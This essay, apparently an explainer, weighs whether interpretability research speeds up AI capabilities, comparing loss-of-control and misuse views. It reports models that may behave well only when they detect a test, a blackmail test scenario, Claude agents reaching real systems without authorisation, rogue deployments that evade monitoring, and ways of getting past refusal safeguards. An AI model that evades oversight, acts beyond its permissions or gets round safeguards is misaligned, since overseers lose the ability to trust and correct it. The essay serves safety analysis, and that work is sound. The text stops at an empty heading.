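# Misalignment and misuse as grounds for judging what interpretability research gives to AI capabilities

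## Two dangers from AI and three kinds of research spillover

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Large models have billions of weights, which are set automatically during training. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody specifies what the network should learn, and a finished model doesn't come with an explanation of how it works. When the model handles a request, the text passes through the layers as long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study weights, activations and learned representations, which are patterns in the weights and activations that stand for concepts.

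Much interpretability research aims to make AI safer. But knowing how a model works helps anyone who wants to change it, including a company that wants a stronger product and a criminal who wants a model without protections. Some researchers who worry about this side effect fear AI systems that escape human control, while others fear people who would use AI as a weapon. These two fears suggest different ways of judging whether an interpretability result has done harm.

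### What a finding looks like

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, describes a method for turning a language model's activations into readable text. The method uses three copies of the model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations, the second learns to describe an activation in plain words, and the third learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Because nobody knows beforehand what an activation means, the researchers cannot mark a description right or wrong. Instead, they score it by how closely the numbers in the rebuilt activation match the original ones.

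Anthropic used the method on its Claude models during testing. One test checks whether a model takes destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the descriptions contained signs that the model had registered the situation as a test, although its written output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

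The gap matters because developers judge a model's safety largely by its behaviour in staged situations. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him with a secret. A model that doesn't blackmail anyone may be safe, or it may behave well only when it detects a test, and its behaviour doesn't show which. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A tool that reads a model's activations offers evidence beyond its output.

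Anthropic also gave the tool to an auditor trying to find the hidden motive of a model deliberately trained to have one. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% without the tool. This is a real gain, but from a low base and on an artificial case. The tool's descriptions sometimes include plainly false details, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list further uses: monitors that halt a harmful answer when suspicious activations appear, "steering" that adds a chosen pattern to the activations to make a model less flattering, and edits that remove dangerous knowledge. They also warn that a partial analysis can create false confidence, since it may miss the part of the network that matters.

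### Loss of control and misuse

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and what would stop it.

In the first threat model, loss of control, the AI system itself causes the harm. A misaligned system, meaning one disposed to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, acts against people's wishes, and they can no longer correct it. This can happen without anyone intending it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, although that goal fitted the training perfectly.

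Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for misalignment to lead to catastrophe. The system must have abilities that could defeat human control, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking countermeasures. It must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere with enough access to do damage. From evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell short of the necessary level. Experts disagreed sharply about the risk. Some thought outcomes as extreme as human extinction were plausible, while others expected that the abilities would never develop or that monitoring would catch the problem.

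The remedies depend on whether the harm comes from a person misusing the model or from the model itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that does not pursue misaligned goals, which requires people to judge its work well even where it outperforms them. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. Interpretability can strengthen both lines of defence.

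In the second threat model, misuse, a person or group deliberately uses AI to do serious harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons. The AI may work exactly as its user wishes. Misuse requires someone with bad intentions to gain access to a system with a dangerous ability, so most of the remedies in Shah and colleagues aim to stop such people from getting or using that ability. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, limit some functions to vetted users and guard the weights against theft. Other remedies protect the target, for instance by using AI to patch the software of critical infrastructure before attackers reach it.

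Several of these barriers are absent with an open-weight model, whose parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the model or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

The two dangers can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. Reducing one danger can also increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though alignment need not do so in principle.

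### Capability spillover

Capability spillover occurs when research done for another purpose unintentionally makes AI more capable, cheaper or easier to abuse. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used an older name, "capabilities externalities", in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, where they urged safety researchers to improve safety relative to capabilities. Their example was anomaly detection, a model's ability to flag unusual inputs. More accurate models tend to be better at this, so a higher score may only reflect a stronger model. But researchers can also improve anomaly detection without raising general ability much, and such work has little spillover.

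Interpretability is an obvious candidate for spillover because, as the forum post *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* puts it, "the better a model is understood, the easier it is to improve." "Improve" can mean several quite different things, so it helps to separate three kinds of spillover. The examples below are invented.

Frontier-advancing spillover makes the most capable AI systems more capable, or brings the next ones sooner. The frontier is the set of most capable systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. For example, a team might study why a model's actions differ from its stated plan, and trace the fault to a component that loses track of earlier steps. If a leading company then repaired that component in its next model, the model could complete month-long engineering projects that no earlier system could.

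Cost-reducing spillover makes an existing ability cheaper to train or run. Suppose researchers map which parts of a model contribute to its answers about chemistry, so that safety auditors know where to look, and find that most of the network contributes nothing to those answers. A start-up then removes the unneeded parts and runs the rest on one ordinary computer. This creates no new ability, but many more people can afford to use the existing one.

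Safeguard-weakening spillover makes an existing model easier to abuse without making it more capable or cheaper. For example, a team might publish exactly which weights an open-weight model uses to recognise requests for malware, hoping that others will reinforce those weights. Someone who has downloaded the model could instead set them to zero to weaken the safeguard.

Interpretability researchers most readily list the third kind of spillover among their own risks. Barez and colleagues call the field's techniques "inherently dual-use" and point out that an attacker who knows which internal mechanism produces refusals can write requests that do not trigger it. Their four classes of interpretability risk are false confidence, tools that fail in deployment, malicious exploitation, and resources drawn away from other safety work, but they do not include faster progress in capabilities.

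### Why one improvement has two effects

Advancing the frontier and cutting costs are harder to separate than the invented examples suggest, because a developer can use a saving in computing power either to lower its bill or to get a better model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) built a simple model of the effects of such savings, starting from the falling price of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price fell because improved chips provide more computing operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result.

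The extended version of the paper (2023) puts this in symbols, slightly simplified here. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, *h*(*i*), and algorithms convert the operations into performance:

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)) = *c*(*i*)

The combined function *c* is compute efficiency, the rate at which money spent on computing turns into performance. It improves over time, so any given sum *i* buys a better model later than it did before (*c*₁(*i*) > *c*₀(*i*)). An interpretability finding that led to a more economical way of training would affect *c* through *a*.

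On a graph of performance against investment, the curve slopes upward because more money buys a better model, and a gain in efficiency lifts the whole curve. Each actor then gets a more capable model for the same money, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Any given level of performance also takes less money to reach, so more actors can afford it, which is the access effect. Both effects follow from the same shift in the curve. If the old sum now buys more than the old performance, then some smaller sum must be enough for the old performance, so long as the curve slopes upward without jumps.

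To see who gains, the paper considers three groups: large investors who try to push the frontier, secondary actors such as smaller companies, and individuals or academics with little money. It assumes that a model acquires some "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. At first nobody can reach it, but as efficiency improves, the large investors cross the threshold, then the secondary actors, and eventually individuals. By then the large investors have moved further ahead, perhaps to a more dangerous Capability Y. The paper concludes that those who spend most will usually reach new abilities first and that others will follow, often without closing the gap. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account by Heim and Pilz, calls the interval before others catch up the "critical period". Society can use this time to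 prepare, but it runs out even if the leader never shares its model, because others learn to train their own.

The "usually" depends on some strong assumptions: that each group's spending stays constant, that every group benefits equally from each advance, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. The leaders have in fact raised their spending faster than everyone else and kept many of their methods secret, both of which lengthen their lead. Equal benefit is a better assumption for a published interpretability result, which every group can read, than for a trade secret. Other departures from these assumptions shorten the lead. Where extra performance stops being useful, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits, the leaders stop gaining and the rest catch up. When a company releases a model's weights, or a thief takes them, others get the model's abilities without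 paying to train it. Some dangerous abilities may never have needed a large investor. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the same year.

The curves are illustrative, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about their slopes, so the model shows the direction of each effect but not its size. It also concerns the cost of training, whereas an interpretability finding might also cut the cost of running an AI model.

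### Same finding, different worries

Suppose an interpretability team publishes a result that makes training more efficient. The strongest systems get stronger, and abilities that were expensive last year get cheaper. People who fear loss of control tend to ask about the stronger systems, while people who fear misuse tend to ask about the cheaper abilities.

People's stated worries reflect this difference. Nate Soares, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supports interpretability research but encourages researchers to keep it closed if their understanding could "significantly advance the capabilities frontier". Adam Gleave, in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, discusses the spread of strong open-weight models that trail the leading ones, and observes that for misuse "bad actors will gravitate to the most vulnerable model".

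Few researchers state this contrast outright, though. It is largely a reconstruction from their arguments about publishing, open-weight models and the pace of progress. Those who break down the claim that interpretability speeds up capabilities may divide it differently. For example, the forum post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* separates findings that improve existing kinds of model from findings that lead to new kinds, and leaves open which danger either would increase.

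The same people often worry about both misuse and misalignment. Richard Ngo said in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that all the speakers at the event accepted at least these two risks, and then proposed dropping the distinction between them. Google DeepMind's plan addresses both. Misuse is linked mainly to wider access and loss of control mainly to better performance, but wider access can also lead to loss of control. Pilz and colleagues point out that if a future model is impossible to control, a careful company may recognise this and refuse to deploy it, but falling costs will keep increasing the number of developers who could build another.

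## Why loss-of-control researchers count advances at the frontier

People who fear loss of control judge an interpretability finding mainly by whether it will bring more capable AI systems sooner. Their reasoning rests on four premises, although few of them set out all four together:

1. Today's AI systems could not escape human correction, but more capable ones might.
2. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, needs time before those systems arrive.
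3. Anything that speeds up the frontier takes away some of that time.
4. A cheaper copy of an existing model takes away very little.

If these premises hold, a finding that improves the best model significantly raises the risk of losing control of AI, while one that lets a start-up run last year's model on a single computer barely raises it. That model might still help someone build a weapon, but this is a risk of misuse rather than loss of control.

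### How close today's systems are to escaping correction

METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

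That supports the first premise, but only narrowly. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. Later reviews give similar support. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

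Models can also do harm without escaping human control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered only in August. People could still discover the incidents and respond, so they had not lost control, but the response came months late.

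People may therefore be unable to correct systems only a little more capable than those at the present frontier. This makes spillover that advances the frontier more worrying, because a modest gain could be enough to produce such a system. The reassurance about cheap copies also holds only until the best models can escape correction, because a cheap copy of one of them can then escape it too.

### What a month is worth

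The best-known argument for protecting the time before dangerous systems arrive is Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel, so a larger field finishes sooner. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If the AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Now suppose a project completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings the AI two years closer. Only 24 years remain, which is too short to finish any of the 25-year pieces.

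Soares used this example against researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his view, they usually speed up alignment work that can be done in parallel but use up calendar time, which is the bottleneck. His clearest example of parallel work comes from interpretability, where a large number of people could use transparency tools to study how an artificial mind thinks. A commenter on the note partly disagreed, arguing that some interpretability work also has to happen in sequence, such as finding out how to interpret a new type of network at all.

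The example has a sharp cut-off because it fixes both dates, but nobody knows either. Let *T* be the time until dangerous systems arrive and *S* the time that alignment research needs. Researchers finish in time if the margin, *T* − *S*, is zero or more. A finding that brings the systems forward by *d* changes the outcome only if the margin is between zero and *d*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between minus ten and plus ten years. Then losing one month has a 1 in 240 chance, or about 0.4%, of changing the outcome. That chance is small for a single project, but large if human control over AI is at stake, and it adds up when many research teams each decide that their own month doesn't matter.

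Extra time also helps only if researchers can use it, and some alignment research cannot start until models reach a certain level. The commenter who saw sequential work in interpretability also pointed out that people can make little sense of what a small network learns from handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret the image features that larger networks learn. If much of the necessary work depends on studying advanced models, extra years with weaker models are less useful. Another possibility is "alignment escape velocity", in which today's methods are enough to align today's systems, and those systems then help align their successors before anyone builds them. This would not require a complete theory in advance, but alignment would have to stay ahead at every step, and a sudden jump at the frontier could still disrupt the process.

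By 2026, the view that safety work needs more time had support inside the leading companies. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities must advance more slowly so that prevention can keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, warned that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support international work on the tools for doing so.

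They agree less on how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A single month can matter less under the more pessimistic estimate. If alignment research is a decade short of time, one month will rarely be decisive, and only a large joint slowdown could help. A month matters most to someone who thinks the race between alignment and capabilities is close.

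### How much one finding can speed things up

A result may help engineers build better models but do little to change when dangerous AI arrives. Loss-of-control researchers count how much sooner it arrives because of the result.

Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies this rule to a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland belongs to. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were no longer than this because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly less capable.

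The same is largely true of a single research finding. Engineers without it will use the next best technique, which may be nearly as good. An interpretability result would have to bring superintelligence forward by more than a month to cancel out the time the 14-day rule would gain. A few results might do that, but most papers surely would not.

One commenter on Soares's note doubted that interpretability affects when advanced AI arrives. The commenter argued that the only capabilities work with a real effect on timelines is scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power. Another accepted that almost everything affects timelines, but thought that other effects often matter more, such as a project's influence on the attitudes of the people who will build advanced AI. Soares himself says in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that anyone campaigning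 for secrecy should start with the direct capabilities research that people publish openly, rather than with interpretability.

### Why capability gains might come before safety

The argument so far applies to any research that might advance the frontier, but Soares adds a claim about interpretability in particular. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought it needed to grow. But he argued that if it ever succeeded enough to make a strategic difference, it would start to stumble on serious capability improvements "before it saves us". The danger therefore rises with the quality of the research. That is why he supports interpretability but also expects that researchers will one day have to share their results only within a closed network.

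Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, expected the same order. He thinks that proper alignment and the detection of deception require vastly more understanding than the field has. As a rough standard, people would probably have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in ordinary program code, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Engineers found today's network designs largely by guesswork, so Bushnaq sees little sign that they are close to the best that existing chips and data allow. Someone who knew enough to write a language model by hand would have a good chance of finding a much better design.

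Both steps are open to doubt. Bushnaq's standard may be too high, because some safety benefits need far less understanding. Anthropic's tool for reading activations revealed that models had registered that they were being tested, and nobody had to write a model by hand first. But an auditor with that tool usually failed to find a hidden motive. Partial tools may be enough for an early warning, but proving that a powerful system is not deceiving people requires something closer to Bushnaq's standard.

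Understanding a model doesn't automatically lead to improvements either. A complete account of GPT-2 would describe the procedures the network acquired in training. It would reveal waste in them, and removing that waste would reduce the compute the model needs. But an advance at the frontier would require better procedures that training had missed, and the account would not necessarily reveal those. Still, researchers who could explain every part of a working language model would probably have learned general principles that designers could apply to new models.

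Past results do little to settle this. Soares and Bushnaq both expect large gains only once interpretability is much better than it is now, so they would predict few gains so far. People who think the gains will never come would predict the same.

A commenter on Soares's post accepted the capability gains and argued that interpretability research is worth them. The commenter compared interpretability to a set of software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes, and objected to treating it as a search for one great insight that a small group could keep to itself. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months early in exchange for a world where everyone can easily look inside their models and does so.

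Judged by the margin *T* − *S*, this bargain is worthwhile if good tools shorten the research alignment needs by more than six months. Soares's distinction between parallel and sequential work gives a reason to doubt this, since tools that many people use mostly speed up the parallel work. The disagreement is therefore more about what kind of alignment work interpretability can replace than about whether it improves capabilities.

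### Olah's bet on trial and error

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected the opposite order. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes his position, and Olah confirmed that the description was largely accurate. He agreed that interpretability probably speeds up capabilities. He was mainly unsure whether people who design models by understanding them can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which software tries many network designs and keeps the best.

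If understanding models turns out to be a better way to improve them than automated search, capabilities will advance faster, which is the main downside of interpretability research. But the whole field will also learn to build models whose workings it understands, which Olah expected to help alignment considerably. If automated search works better, interpretability won't bring this benefit, but it won't speed up capabilities either, and researchers can still use it to check finished models for problems.

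In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah wrote that existing methods were such "formidable competitors" that design based on understanding had a long way to go before it could rival them. Meanwhile, he expected interpretability to bring other significant benefits, as it already had. He said he would be more cautious about this argument if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating capabilities. His confidence was therefore a judgement about the state of the field in 2019, which later evidence could overturn.

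In the same discussion, a forum member called Raemon suggested that developers who work blindly might never reach general intelligence, while those with a moderate understanding might know enough to build a dangerous system but not enough to make it safe. Hubinger answered that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so understanding is probably not required, although it might make the task much easier. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, distrusted Raemon's objection because in most of engineering, people who understand their materials build things that do what they want. The objection also assumes that there is a range of understanding at which people can build capable but unsafe AI, and that the field is just below it. Shah noted that anyone who believes in such a range should expect researchers to reach it before they reach safety,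 and so should favour either secrecy or a rush to get through it.

Soares and Bushnaq believe something close to that. Shah's reply works well against someone who considers the dangerous zone a remote possibility, but METR's findings on rogue deployments have since made the assumption less far-fetched.

Two later developments have conflicting implications for Olah's forecast. As models grow, experiments on full-sized ones cost more. A commenter on Soares's post reported an argument that this might drive capabilities researchers away from tinkering and towards interpretability as a source of ideas. But according to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies also believe they could be close to automating AI research. With automated researchers, trial and error would take less human labour, though no less computing power. They could also search the interpretability literature for anything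 useful far more thoroughly than human engineers do.

### The bitter lesson

A more general argument for Olah's side comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Chess programmers spent years building their understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

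Sutton draws a general lesson from these cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, this helps for a while, and then progress stalls until someone succeeds with more computation. If this lesson applies to interpretability, any improvement based on knowing how a model works will soon be obsolete, and the frontier will advance at the pace of computing power whatever interpretability researchers publish.

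This reply has a weak point on its own terms, because Sutton is concerned with what wins over decades and says that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". People who think dangerous systems may be a few years away care about the short term. An insight that gives the leading developers a stronger model next year brings the danger closer, even if scaling makes the insight irrelevant five years later.

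In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the reply from a different position. He is an interpretability researcher who wants the field to improve models, and he lists cases where he thinks it has. He accepts that scaling overtakes highly customised systems, but denies that changes inspired by interpretability have to be highly customised.

Potts's example is how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps track of word order. Early versions used absolute positional encodings, which mark each word with its place in the text, such as first or five-hundredth. Researchers studied transformers and their learned representations, identified the limits of this method and found schemes that work better at scale. These schemes helped make it possible for current models to handle very long texts. Potts says that scaling up the old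 encodings would not have been enough. The new schemes removed an obstacle to scaling without building knowledge of language or the world into the model.

The example shows that analysis and scale can work together. It is weaker evidence about interpretability as a distinct field, because Potts himself says interpretability guided this research only "in a broad sense". Much of the research was ordinary engineering work to find the cause of a problem.

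A more ambitious version comes from Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability during training to choose what a model learns from each piece of data. In one example, a model trained on texts that solve simple sums in pirate speech would normally get better at arithmetic and also start to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can break each change to the model into labeled parts, so that an algorithm can keep the arithmetic and leave out the pirate talk.

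Goodfire places its approach on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson" because the approach adds computation to a general training method and doesn't write human rules into the model. The company therefore expects a much better return from scaling. If that proves correct, more computing power would make the insight more valuable, and the bitter lesson would not stop interpretability research from advancing the frontier. It would also be the outcome Olah hoped for, since the same tools could keep unwanted traits out of a model. So far, however, this is a company's forecast about its own approach, and Goodfire says its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

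Even if the bitter lesson holds without exception and no interpretability finding ever advances the frontier, cost-reducing spillover would remain. Sutton's examples are contests for the best performance, and the winners had far more computing power than earlier researchers could use. He notes that if the available computation stayed constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. A small company or a criminal group with a fixed budget is in that position over a short period. If interpretability researchers discover that half of a model is unnecessary for some task, such a group can run a model it couldn't afford before, even though a leading company could get a better result with a hundred times the computing power. The bitter lesson can therefore reassure people who worry about advances at the frontier, but not people who worry about who else gets access.

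### Savings that return to the frontier

Critics of the premise that cheap copies take away little time object that leading developers also benefit from lower costs and rarely respond by spending less. The same spillover that reduces costs for a start-up advances the frontier when a leading company puts the savings into a stronger model.

This reasoning underlies a rule of thumb for interpretability researchers, which is to treat a project as dangerous if it makes powerful models easier or more efficient to train. Such a project would have an effect like making every AI chip on Earth ten times as fast. Researchers who follow the rule don't have to predict how each company will use an efficiency gain, which would be impossible. The rule also suits people who agree with an anonymous expert quoted in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* that "any marginal slowdown of capabilities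 advancements" is important.

A commenter on that post thought this went too far, because the effect on safety depends on which capability improves. A model that gets slightly better at making itself understandable to people might be safer overall. But this argument is a poor defence of cheaper training, which developers can use for any model, including ones that people can't understand.

The rule is less convincing when a technique works only on small models, or when the leading companies have already discovered it and kept it secret. Publishing it then does little to advance the frontier, so someone who fears only loss of control has little reason to object. The rule also leaves out methods that make a finished model cheaper to run. If companies use AI agents for their research, these methods let them run more agents for the same money, so the argument about reinvestment applies to these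 methods too.

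## Why misuse researchers count cost and diffusion

For people who fear misuse, a model well behind the frontier can still be a serious danger. If it can help someone build a weapon, it remains dangerous after a better model appears, and it gets cheaper and more people can use it.

Misuse researchers start from a fixed threshold of capability. A model above it can help an attacker kill many people or shut down essential services, while a model below it adds little to what the attacker could do alone. The researchers also assume that a very small share of people would cause mass harm if they could. As more people get access to a model above the threshold, so do more of these potential attackers. Price, hardware and safeguards limit that access, so loosening any of these limits adds risk, even if no company ever trains a stronger model.

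Let *N* be the number of people with access to a model above the threshold, *q* the share of them who would attempt mass harm, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is:

*N* × *q* × *s*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *q* is one in a million and *s* is one in ten. The expected number of attacks is then 0.001 if 10,000 people have access to the model, and 1 if ten million people have access to the same model. In practice *q* would probably rise as well, because a company can vet 10,000 customers much more easily than ten million.

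The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point traces modern terrorism partly to the invention of dynamite in 1867 and to new means of communication such as the telegraph and the steam-powered printing press. Armies already had more destructive weapons, but small groups could obtain and carry dynamite.

Spillover from interpretability research raises *N* whether it lowers the cost of models or weakens their safeguards. But halving the cost of a model far below the threshold adds almost nothing to the risk of mass harm. The threshold is a simplification, since a model that helps with half the steps of an attack is already useful to the attacker, but the argument works equally well if the danger rises gradually with a model's ability.

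### How quickly open-weight models follow

When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long a new ability stays with a few companies.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released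 the weights on 4 November, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) ranked models on the group's index of cyber ability. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

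These figures depend a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, possibly because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Public tests may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Closed models may also exist for months before their developers release them, which would make the true lag longer.

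*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test is better evidence of how models compare than of how often they would break into a real company.

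AISI repeated the comparison with newer models and harder simulated networks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The open-weight Kimi matched a closed model from June on three of these networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. The lag between open-weight and closed models had stayed roughly the same since July, but the models that anyone could download had become better at hacking.

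For someone worried about models crossing a fixed threshold of ability, a steady lag only delays the danger. If the leading company crosses the threshold in January and open-weight models lag by five months, anyone can download a model with that ability in June. The lag also limits the harm a single interpretability finding can do. If the finding lets a small group reproduce a closed model's dangerous ability, the group gains at most the months until an open-weight model with that ability would have appeared anyway.

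### Price, hardware and safeguards

Someone who downloads a model still has to run it, and this is getting cheaper too. At the developers' list prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, so this comparison overstates its price advantage. But on short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's model both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's model cost 28 cents.

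When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the repaired code before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the repairs to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Users could have lost saved passwords and private files just by loading a malicious page.

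A criminal gang can already afford $1,000, so a finding that halved the price would not give many more gangs this ability. But each gang could attack twice as many targets for the same money. In cybersecurity, cost affects the number of attempts as well as the number of attackers, and the formula above leaves this out.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle, at least for people who want to run the best models privately. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the model would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly fifty times what a top gaming graphics card holds. Most people will therefore pay a company to run it for them. Moonshot charges half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), but running the model for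 users gives a company a chance to notice abuse.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier's performance within a year. An interpretability finding about which parts of a large model can be removed could shorten that delay, and so move a dangerous ability from rented computers to private ones, where nobody monitors its use.

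The safeguards on some open-weight models are weak even before anyone tries to remove them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, but others have found similar weaknesses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses. The problem doesn't seem confined to one company. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by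 Tech Against Terrorism.

If a model refuses almost nothing, an interpretability paper on how it refuses gives an attacker very little. Research that weakens safeguards as a side effect does the most harm where those safeguards currently work, so a paper that helped people get past the protections of the best closed models would be much more dangerous.

### Whether cheap models catch up with the best

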